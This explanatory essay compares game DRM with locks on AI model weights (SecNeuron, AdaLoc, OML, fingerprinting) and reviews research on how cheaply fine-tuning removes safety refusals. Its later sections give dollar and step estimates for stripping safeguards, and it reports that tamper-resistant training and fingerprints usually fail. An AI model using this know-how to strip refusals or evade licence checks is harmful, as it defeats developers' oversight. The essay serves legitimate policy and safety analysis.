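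People can sometimes rebuild a missing server, but the work is slow. Volunteers spent years writing imitations of the servers for *World of Warcraft*, Blizzard's online role-playing game. One of these, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players, according to its organisers, when it closed under legal pressure in April 2016. Running such a service takes machines, money and a public address, so its organisers are much easier to find than someone who shares a file.

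Buyers can lose access to a game that relies on online checks when the publisher stops supporting it. Ubisoft closed the servers of its racing game *The Crew* in March 2024, a little over nine years after release, and the game stopped working even for people who played alone. Volunteers had a replacement server running about a year and a half later. Owners have little protection against such decisions because, as James (2026) points out in *Your digital game library is yours, until it's not*, a distributor can revoke the licence for a digital game at any time.

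2K will close the servers for *NBA 2K25* on 1 January 2027, a little over two years after the game came out. Gamereactor's *NBA 2K25's Online Era Ends, Taking MyCareer With It* (2026) reports that players will lose a single-player career mode, because its progress and currency depend on the servers, while four other modes should stay playable offline. The game also reportedly received the 14-day token. If that check is still in place, 2K can keep its promise of offline play only by removing the check or ensuring that Denuvo keeps issuing tokens.

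### One copy is enough

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Microsoft engineers Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, explains why locks on widely sold files tend to fail. It assumes that some fraction of users will always manage to get a widely distributed file in a form they can copy, that users will copy things if they can and if they want them, and that users have fast connections to one another. The paper calls the resulting sharing network the darknet. If it works well, almost nobody needs to break the lock, because everybody else can get the copy from the person who did.

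The risk that someone will break a file's protection and share the result depends heavily on how many people have the file. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 99.995% with a million buyers and 0.05% with 50.

The paper concluded that even a weak lock can do a lot of good if people share only within small, separate groups, because somebody has to break a copy or bring one in for each group. Where sharing is efficient, it predicted that sellers would have to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. It said stricter locks could backfire by making the legal product worse than the free one.

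The usual reply is that sharing is never quite that efficient. Free copies arrive late, may contain malware and miss out on updates, and each drawback persuades some people to pay. Such drawbacks also matter to pirates. The 2026 bypass of Denuvo requires users to turn off some of Windows' security features, and Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, says that cracks without this drawback remained popular even though the bypass was available on the day of release.

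### What a delay is worth

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*, University of North Carolina researcher William Volckmann estimates how delaying piracy affects a game's revenue. The study covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

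The study relies on the fact that publishers cannot predict when somebody will crack a game. In a passage that TweakTown quotes, Volckmann describes using this randomness to estimate what the protection is worth. If the timing really is random, games that pirates cracked early should otherwise resemble those they cracked late, so a sharper fall in sales after an early crack is probably the result of piracy.

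| When somebody cracks the game | Estimated loss of total revenue | Loss on a game that would have earned $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 20% | $10 million |
| After 6 weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | close to zero | close to zero |

The percentages come from WN Hub's *Study* (2024), and The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes the first and last from the study's summary. On these figures, a lock that is cracked after six weeks instead of in the first week saves 15% of a game's revenue, or $7.5 million in the example. Another six weeks without a crack saves only $2.5 million more, because most buyers buy a game early. heise online's *Games* reports Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could remove the lock after about 12 weeks with "minimal losses".

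These are probably the best numbers available, but I would not lean on them too precisely.

Reviews and player counts track sales only roughly. Pirates may also crack the most popular games first, in which case the timing of cracks is not entirely random. The estimate leaves out Denuvo's fee and sales lost to customers who refuse to buy games that contain it. The sample ends in 2022, well before launch-day bypasses became routine. If copy protection no longer delays piracy at all, the same research implies that it is worth almost nothing, which may be why 2K tried something new.

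Some publishers already do roughly what Volckmann recommends. The makers of *007 First Light* removed Denuvo after two months, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version just two months after*. Denuvo's lawyers list the game among those a pirate had cracked, so Denuvo may have had little left to protect.

### What the law adds

Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids supplying others with tools to do so. The section has exceptions, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones. One of these, first granted in 2015, lets owners restore a game for their own local play after the publisher has shut down the server that authorised it.

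Denuvo used this law in September 2026, when it sued an anonymous person known as voices38 in a federal court in California. The complaint concerns 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them, so it could not sue for copying. But the law lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue, and Denuvo argues that cracks damage its whole business of selling protection. It wants damages and a court order against cracking any game it protects, including future ones. Van der Sar believes this is Denuvo's first case against a cracker in an American court.

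Denuvo first has to identify the person it is suing. In October the court let it demand information from the chat service Discord, the forum Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. The judge approved nine requests for data, down from the 46 Denuvo originally wanted, according to Frank (2026), in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the requests did not identify the cracker. Discord had only the empty record of a deleted account. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for seven accounts, but the billing names did not match and the data pointed to several countries.

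In late November, Denuvo asked for 90 more days, which would run until 15 March (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*). Denuvo hopes to learn more from email and internet providers. New cracks have kept appearing in the meantime.

The suit has had some effect on others. DenuvOwO, a group behind many of the 2026 bypasses, announced that it was stopping after Denuvo began trying to identify voices38 (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Even if the defendant never appears, a judgment would make it easier to get accounts and download links taken down. The law seems to work best on people who can be identified and located and who have something to lose. That describes most businesses and is a large part of why companies pay for software they could get for free.

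An AI developer might have more trouble using section 1201 than a game publisher does, because the section covers locks on copyrighted works and model weights may not qualify, for the reasons Chae and colleagues give. A developer who supplies a closed model inside its own runtime has a stronger case, because copyright protects the runtime as ordinary software. A permissive licence on an open-weight model already authorises everyone to change it, so removing a check from the model would hardly count as breaking a lock.

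### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The darknet argument applies to small models almost unchanged. People routinely share games as large as *NBA 2K27*, which needs 110 GB of disk space, and the compressed Muse Glimmer file is less than a sixth of that size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to share because its 3 trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits each, but anyone who can afford a server to run it can afford the disks.

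A publisher earns money from a locked game until somebody cracks it, but an open-weight model is unlocked from the day of its release, so a check provides none of the delay that Volckmann found so valuable. A game's checks are also part of its own code, and a pirate has to remove them without breaking the game, whereas a user of open weights can simply switch to a runtime without the check.

The two kinds of check also have different aims. A publisher that loses 20% of its revenue to piracy may be content with the other 80%. A government that wants to keep a model away from a few skilled attackers gains little if everyone else complies, because those attackers are the people most likely to get round a check. The inconvenience of a check would still deter careless or half-hearted misuse, which may be a large share of the total. A delay of some months could also help if defenders used it to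 fix the weaknesses that a new model can find.

Closed models on customers' premises are closer to games, and in one respect they are easier to protect. A developer might have 50 such customers instead of a million, and would know who they are. But a model near the frontier is far more valuable than a $70 game, and foreign intelligence services may want it. If each of the 50 customers had a 1% chance of losing an unlocked copy through theft or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

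Game publishers got their most durable protection by keeping part of the program on the server. An AI developer can do the same, or keep all the weights there by offering only a hosted model. But hospitals that want a local model usually want to keep their data in the building and avoid depending on someone else's servers. A lockout like the one that cost *SimCity* players a week of entertainment would be more serious for a hospital, whose doctors could lose a tool they rely on.

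## Can a model be locked so that it runs only with permission?

A developer can lock a model well enough to make a stolen copy nearly useless to someone who has never had the key. The lock is much weaker against a customer whose permission has ended, because that customer has already received a working key or working weights and the lock can't force their return. Locks therefore suit closed models sold to known customers, but hardly suit open-weight models.

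Model locking alters or encrypts the weights so that they work properly only with a key. Unlike a check in the runtime, a lock still works if the user switches to another program, because no program can get sensible answers from scrambled or incomplete weights.

### SecNeuron: one file, a key for each task

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting a single model once, so that the developer does not have to store and ship a separate version for each kind of customer. Every customer downloads the same file, and each customer's key decrypts only the parts needed for the tasks that customer is permitted to use. A hospital, for example, could receive a key that covers diagnosis but not writing code.

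The hard part is finding those parts, because most neurons (small units of the network, each with its own weights) help with many tasks. The developer runs sample text for each task through the model and scores every neuron:

score = average activity on this task − λ × highest average activity on any other task

The number λ sets the penalty for neurons that other tasks also use. The scheme encrypts the highest-scoring neurons for each task, about 15%, with that task's key. Neurons that two tasks share have a separate key, which customers of either task can use. The remaining neurons have a key that any customer with at least one permission can use.

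A second layer of encryption attaches a rule to each of these keys, such as "the institution is a hospital and has a licence". The developer gives each customer a short secret key that encodes the customer's attributes and unlocks only the parts of the model whose rules those attributes satisfy. The customer's software removes any neurons it can't decrypt, so that their scrambled numbers don't disrupt the rest of the model.

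The assumed adversary is the customer, who can inspect the whole file. The customer may have permission to use the model for some tasks or for none. The table shows results for OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of tokens in a test text that the model predicted correctly.

| Permission for | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 47% | 61% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
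| Health, maths and stories | 46% | 29% | 25% | 62% | 55% |
| Health and maths | 46% | 28% | 25% | 62% | 24% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is the strongest result. Someone without a key has a file of encrypted numbers and would have to break standard encryption to use it.

The lock is less effective when a customer has permission to use some skills but not others. Withholding health and code from the larger Gemma-2-27b reduced its accuracy at predicting code tokens from 82% to 51%. Wang, Du and colleagues give an example in which a model with code accuracy somewhat above 35% could no longer write meaningful code, but that is weak evidence about a model at 51%. They also say that recovering a withheld skill would mean searching through 2¹²⁸ possible keys. That is true of recovering the original neurons, but a customer might instead train the skill back into the parts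 of the model they can already use, which the experiments did not test.

The overhead is small. Encrypting the 6.4 GB model took 137 seconds, and the developer does it only once. Decryption took 45 to 167 seconds, depending on the method. To change a customer's permissions, the developer makes a new 694-byte key, which takes 6 milliseconds, and the customer decrypts the file again. To withdraw a permission, the developer can issue a narrower key, but the encryption can't force the customer to delete the old one.

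### AdaLoc: the missing weights are the key

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a system that locks a model by setting the most important 5% of its weights, judged by their size, to zero. The original values of those weights are the key, and putting them back restores the model.

AdaLoc is meant to keep a model locked after updates, which earlier locks of this kind did not. When the researchers trained models with three earlier locks on new image tasks, the models gave 76% to 93% correct answers without the key, because the extra training had repaired the damage done by the locks. AdaLoc confines all further training to the key, so the rest of the network never changes and remains useless on its own. A developer can also update every customer's model by sending out a new key instead of the whole file.

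On a test with 100 categories of image, the model ResNet-152 scored 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it, which is no better than guessing. A small language model that sorts news stories into four topics fell from 87% to 25% without the key, also the level of guessing. Restricting updates to 5% of the weights lowers scores only slightly on most of the tests, but on one test of sentiment in tweets, a model updated this way scored 66%, compared with 75% for ordinary training.

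A mathematical bound helps explain why removing so few weights does so much damage. If the lock zeroes the largest weights in each of *L* layers, and these make up a fraction *α* of each layer's weights, the main term in the upper limit on how much the model's outputs can vary shrinks to at most (1 − *α*)^*L* of its former size. With 5% of the weights zeroed in each of 50 layers, the term shrinks to at most about 8%. A model whose outputs barely vary gives much the same answer to every input. The bound relies on simplified assumptions about how weights are distributed, so the measured scores are better evidence.

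Wang, Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a leaked copy of the locked model, can see every remaining weight, and has up to a fifth of the relevant training data. When they tried to restore the model by further training, their best scores on three image tests were 28%, 27% and 6%, compared with 89% to 93% with the key. This is a good result, but only for models that classify images. The researchers did not test models that generate text, and they warn that the ability of such models may be spread more thinly across the weights.

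The model's owner holds the key and releases it to users who prove their identity. The researchers leave revoking the key to future work, so that problem remains unsolved. The key is also large. For Muse Glimmer, 5% of the weights would be about 1.5 billion numbers, or 3 GB at 16 bits each. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest keeping the key in protected hardware, but they say the kind of chip they discuss typically has around 10 MB of secure memory.

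### OML: permission for every question

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, have a more ambitious goal. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model, but the owner could charge for its use and enforce rules about it. In the ideal version, each question needs its own permission:

1. The user's program computes a short code from the question and sends it to the owner. The code does not reveal the question.
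2. If the owner approves, it returns a signed permission that is valid only for that question.
3. The model receives the question and the permission together, and gives a good answer only if they match.

This is a check-in requirement with a token that lasts for one question. The owner could cut off a user within seconds. But the model could not run without a connection, and if the owner's server failed, every customer's model would stop at once.

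The assumed adversary has the whole file and can study or alter any part of it. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a person could trivially remove a signature check placed in front of an ordinary model. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model. They compare several ways of enforcing permission:

| Method | When it acts | Extra computing | Can users read the weights? | Can users change the model? |
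|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (making the program hard to understand) | Before an answer | Negligible | No | No |
| Protected hardware | Before an answer | Moderate | No | Yes |
| Computing on encrypted data | Before an answer | Very high | No | Yes |
| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | After a violation | Low | Yes | Yes |

Obfuscation requires few resources, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. A theoretical form would provably work, but it is far too slow to use.

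Computing on encrypted data is secure, but takes roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary computation. A laptop that normally produces 27 tokens a second would need between 37 seconds and an hour for each token. The user would also have to send every answer to the owner for decryption, which would not work for a hospital that wants to keep its data in the building.

OML 1.0, the version the team built and tested, can detect use without permission but cannot block it. The developer trains the model to give unusual, secret responses to a set of secret questions, which together serve as a fingerprint. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to get permission for each use. Testers then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives a secret response and there is no record of permission for that use, the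 company loses its deposit.

If a company skips permission for a fraction *α* of its queries, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *α*)^*n*. With 1,024 fingerprints, a company that skips permission for 1.4% of its queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding 1,024 fingerprints left performance close to normal, and 712 of them survived ordinary further training.

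But these tests work only on a service that testers can access. They can't detect someone running the model privately at home, and the weights work without permission. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 does not achieve the "loyal" part of their goal, and they expect the full version to take years of research.

### Training a model to ask for permission is not a lock

Some systems look like locks but leave the weights usable. In *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the developer labels each user, document and tool with permissions. The developer then trains the model to write a short check before it answers, stating what permission the request needs, what permission the user has, and whether they match. If they don't, the model refuses.

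The method works well in the setting it was designed for. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 67.8% correctly for authorised users, compared with 68.2% after ordinary training. The gap was larger on a broader test of knowledge, at 62.9% compared with 69.5%. The model refused nearly all unauthorised requests. Prompts written to bypass the refusals succeeded at most 0.27% of the time, but up to 9% of the time on a smaller model.

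The user's permissions are in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. On a hosted service, the provider writes this prompt and users can't edit it. But people who run the model on their own machine write the prompt themselves, so they could grant themselves permission.

A signed token could prevent forged passes, but a program outside the model would probably have to verify the signature, and the owner controls that program too. The knowledge also stays in the weights. Li and colleagues tested their system against clever prompts but not against further training, which anyone with the weights can do. Chain-of-Authorization is useful for a company that wants its assistant to keep salary data from junior staff, but it does not stop the owner of a machine from running a model.

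### The customer who stops complying

The real locks have a different weakness. A processor needs the true weights to compute an answer, so an authorised customer's machine must at some point hold a working model, or at least the part the customer has paid for. A customer with full control of the machine can in principle keep a copy and then run it in an ordinary runtime without the key or the licence server.

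Expiry dates do not solve this, because a decryption key that opens a file today will still open it next year. A developer can store a date with the key and write software that deletes the key when the date passes, but that is another check in the runtime and has the same problems.

The developer can still withhold the next version. This may be enough for a business, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a customer cut off from updates would soon have nothing better than a model anyone can download for free. Withholding updates does much less for a government worried about a dangerous model, because the old version stays as dangerous as it was.

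Authorised users sometimes leak models. In early 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was a proprietary model its developer had shared privately with early customers. The developer, the French company Mistral, said that an employee of one of those customers had leaked it. Encrypting the file would have protected it on the way to the customer, but would not have stopped an employee who could copy the decrypted weights.

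### What the designers propose

SecNeuron's design partly addresses this problem by giving each customer less to leak. In the earlier example, 50 customers each had a 1% chance of leaking an unlocked copy. Suppose the developer splits them evenly among five tasks. The chance of at least one leak is still about 40%, but somebody who wanted all five parts would need a leak from every group. If leaks are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 125,000. This helps only if customers want narrow models. A customer with permission for everything can leak everything, and Wang, Du and colleagues don't claim to protect against a group of customers who together hold all the permissions.

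All three teams also suggest keeping the key in protected hardware, usually a secure enclave, an area of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and gives the customer only the answers. This addresses the main weakness, because the customer never holds the key or the unlocked weights, and the enclave can stop running the model when a permission runs out. The hardware now enforces the permission, and the encryption only keeps the file from being used anywhere else. The main question then becomes how far the developer can trust an enclave inside somebody else's building.

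Even a perfect enclave has to release answers, and answers carry information about the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also estimate how many answers a copier needs. To train an imitation with an average error of at most *ε*, and a chance of failure of at most *δ*, the number required is proportional to

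(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

where *d* measures the complexity of the kind of model involved. An imitation with half the error takes four times as many answers. The formula has unknown constants, so it does not tell a developer where to set the limit, but it does imply that there should be one. An enclave could count queries and stop at a maximum. A hospital that used the model heavily might reach a low limit through honest work, and a high limit might allow a fairly good imitation.

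The other common proposal is tracing, in which the developer puts a different fingerprint in each customer's copy. If a copy turns up in public, the fingerprint identifies the customer who had it. Tracing would not have kept miqu-1-70b off the internet, but a customer who expects to be identified has a reason to guard its copy and supervise its staff. It works best with the same customers that copyright law reaches, because they are identifiable, have signed a contract and have something to lose.

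Fingerprints are easier to remove than their designers hoped. Nasery and colleagues, four of whom also worked on OML, tested whether ten recent schemes could identify a copied model hosted by a dishonest company. For nine schemes, 94% to 100% of the secret questions failed to identify the model, and for the tenth, 65% failed. The model remained useful to ordinary users. Most earlier tests had covered only accidental damage, such as that caused by routine further training.

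A newer fingerprinting design, *EverTracer* (2025), did well against several kinds of alteration. It needs some access to the probabilities a suspect model assigns to words, which many services do not show. Its developers do not yet know whether it would survive a tool made to erase fingerprints.

Several customers can also compare their copies and hide the differences that would identify them. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for two simple forms of this collusion, the number of fingerprints needed to find the culprits grows only slowly with the number of customers, although it grows steeply with the number who collude. Their method needs far too many fingerprints to be practical against colluders who may use any strategy. A developer should probably treat a matching fingerprint as good evidence of a leak, and the lack of a match as very weak evidence that there was none.

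### Which releases could use a lock

A lock works best when a developer sells a closed model to a few dozen identified customers, each with a contract and suitable hardware. Encryption protects the file in transit and on stolen disks. The enclave makes it harder for the customer to keep a working copy, the fingerprint may show who leaked one, and the contract lets the developer sue a customer who breaks it. Each of these measures can fail, but a customer who wanted to cheat would have to worry about all of them.

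The case for locks is weaker on phones and other consumer devices. It helps that the maker chooses the hardware. Wang, Du and colleagues suggest that a phone could switch off some of a model's skills when a parent turns on a child mode, and a child probably couldn't get around that. But a lock meant to keep the model itself secret would have to hold on millions of devices, because anyone who broke it on one could put an unlocked copy online.

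The developer of an open-weight model has to decide who gets the key. The lock does nothing if everyone gets it, but if only approved users do, most people who download the file cannot run, study or improve the model.

Cheng and colleagues call their approach "open-access", but they compare it to ordinary compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. Users of open-weight models also expect to read the weights, compress them to fit a smaller machine, train them further and share the results. Of the methods compared above, only fingerprinting lets users both read the weights and change the model, but it does not stop anyone from running the model.

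A developer could try releasing most of a model openly while encrypting a few sensitive skills so that only approved laboratories can use them. SecNeuron would allow this. Only the unencrypted part would be open-weight in the usual sense, and the protection would depend on how hard it is to train the missing skills back into that part.

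## What does it cost to train a requirement out of an open-weight model?

Current evidence suggests that training a check-in requirement out of a model that fits on a home computer would cost between a few dollars and a few hundred, and that the model would keep most of its other abilities. The user has to change the weights because the requirement is trained into them, and this takes computing time and some skill. Avoiding a check in the runtime requires no retraining, because another program can load the published weights without the check.

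This estimate is an inference, because none of the tests described below involved a demand for a licence token. Researchers have instead measured how well safety refusals survive further training, and how long a model stays ignorant of a dangerous subject. In the closest experiments, Li and colleagues did not test their permission checks against further training, and Wang, Ma and colleagues found that further training largely undid older locks on image models.

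The best-studied comparison for a trained-in check-in is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. The model's weights could usually produce an answer, but the developer has trained it to refuse. A trained-in check-in would work in much the same way, with the model refusing any request when a token is missing.

### What removing refusals has cost

The usual way to remove refusals is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The altered model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. Newer models do not seem to be any harder to alter.

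The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the cost in time and data. Even the methods that developers have designed to withstand tampering, it warns, give way within minutes to a few dozen training examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that overcoming a much stronger safeguard, one that lasts for thousands of training steps, might still take only minutes and tens of dollars. (In each step, the training program looks at a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.)

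The broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. *TamperBench* attacked each model in nine ways, with many variations of each attack, and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth, for example from 45% to 40.5%.

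For every model, at least one attack met this condition and raised the model's harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did not appear to be more resistant. In a smaller set of tests, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88, and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93 after training on just 64 examples.

The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful result, one 8-billion-parameter model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker who damages a model that badly has gained little, but other attacks on the same model left its abilities almost intact.

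Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents might similarly weaken a trained-in check-in requirement without meaning to. This is a concern because adapting a model to one's own work is a main reason for choosing open weights.

Skill used to be a larger obstacle than money. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing guardrails once took time and deep expertise, but has become much more accessible and popular in recent months. Most people who want an altered model don't need to remove the guardrails themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight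 model gpt-oss without its guardrails appeared after its release in August 2025, and Hugging Face has thousands of such versions of advanced models in all.

Few developers publish their own measurements. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it this way before release.

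These figures all come from models smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Altering that model would cost more because it would take at least the kind of server needed to run it. There is no obvious reason its refusals would be harder to remove, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models.

### How removal compares with training

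A price of $100 is easier to judge next to the cost of training the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 15,632 chip-hours on 128 Nvidia H100s. The longest attacks on it took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 chip-hours. The two figures are comparable because both chips do arithmetic at about the same speed.

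| | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 to $3 an hour | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 15,632 | $31,000 to $47,000 | 550 billion tokens |
| Longest further training | 34 | $70 to $100 | 305 million tokens |
| Ratio | 460 to 1 | 460 to 1 | 1,800 to 1 |

The further training therefore cost about 0.2% as much as the original training. The gap is larger when measured by the amount of training text, probably because small jobs use the chips less efficiently.

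Removing an added behaviour probably costs less than 0.2% of the training cost. These attacks ran for about 10,000 steps because O'Brien and colleagues were testing an unusually durable safeguard. They report that other researchers have consistently undone ordinary safeguards within several hundred steps. A 500-step attack on the same equipment would take about 1.7 chip-hours and cost roughly $5, which is 1/9,000 of the training cost. Someone who needed 40 attempts would spend up to $200 on computing, plus their own time.

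The gap should be wider for commercial models, because developers train them on trillions of tokens and the number of examples needed to remove a refusal does not seem to grow in proportion. If the 34 chip-hours scaled with model size, Muse Glimmer would need about 150, costing $300 to $450, compared with roughly $10 million for its original training.

### Training that is meant to resist tampering

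Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards last longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 of them and sorts them by their intended effect on an attacker. Most are meant to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour. One method, for example, simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for refusing even after the simulated attack has changed its weights. Others are meant to make the model self-destruct, so that training it on harmful material also wrecks its general abilities.

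According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. Zloczower and colleagues also describe an earlier evaluation of two well-known defences in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

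Part of the problem is that the developer has to finalise the defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to keep training. To see how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same attack at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and continued each run for 3,375 steps instead of stopping early. They scored harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and general ability as the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests.

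All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average increase was 0.37, but the smallest was only 0.02, so the count alone makes the defences look less effective than they were. The table gives four results, all at the highest intensity.

| Defence | Model | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama 2 7B | 0.39 | 45% | 54% |
| CTRAP | Zephyr 7B | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |
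| VAA | Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 46% | 26% |
| VAA | Zephyr 7B | below 0.07 throughout | 43% | 38% |

Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing when its internal signals are disturbed, failed completely here, and the attacked model even scored better on the general tests. The model defended with CTRAP, a self-destruction method, became very harmful while losing only 7 points of ability. On Llama 3.1, all six defended models ended within about 0.01 of the undefended model's harmfulness under the same attack.

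VAA did better. On Qwen3, the attacker got a moderately harmful model that had lost much of its ability. On Zephyr, the defence held at every attack intensity, but it lowered the model's score before the attack from the ordinary version's 66% to 43%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and cannot say whether VAA would withstand a longer attack. VAA's performance is still the best evidence in their results that this kind of training can work, at least on some models.

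TamperBench found the same trade-off between resistance and ability. The TAR defence, which trains against simulated attacks, lowered the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from 45% to about 18%. About 8 points of that loss came from failures to format answers correctly, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences left Llama models scoring 7% to 9%, no better than guessing on a test with ten options, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

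The defences were more useful against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tried one with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful material, roughly what might happen by accident. Booster, a defence they tuned for this case, reduced one attacked model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. A check-in requirement protected like this might survive careless fine-tuning, but probably not a deliberate attempt to remove it.

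Self-destruction would also be awkward to adapt to a check-in. It depends on telling harmful training from ordinary training, so that only harmful training ruins the model. A check-in applies to every use of the model, and training that weakens the check-in could look just like a hospital teaching the model its own terminology. A defence that ruined the model after such training would take away much of what people want from open weights.

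### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable safeguard tested so far is leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They gave the models nearly the same training, but for some they left out most of the documents connected with biological weapons.

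To find those documents, the researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the collection. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested knowledge of biology that is related to making a weapon but less sensitive, not the ability to make one. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

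| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, with the options shown | 43% | 35% |
| Biology questions, without the options shown | 36% | 24% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject and were otherwise about as able as before. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into them, with up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The best safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking, an added safeguard that scrambles a model's internal handling of a forbidden subject, but did not affect the filtered models.

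O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The biology collection they used and its related test sets cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

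Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can give lasting protection when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a narrow topic. They also cite a test by OpenAI's researchers that found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The details of the filter may explain the difference, but developers seldom publish enough about their methods for anyone to check. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and weaker than others of their size, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

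### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than an added behaviour

A model gains most of its knowledge during its first and longest stage of training, from billions or trillions of tokens. Safety training comes later and is much shorter. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Removing the wrapper leaves those abilities in place, so an attacker does not have to teach the model anything.

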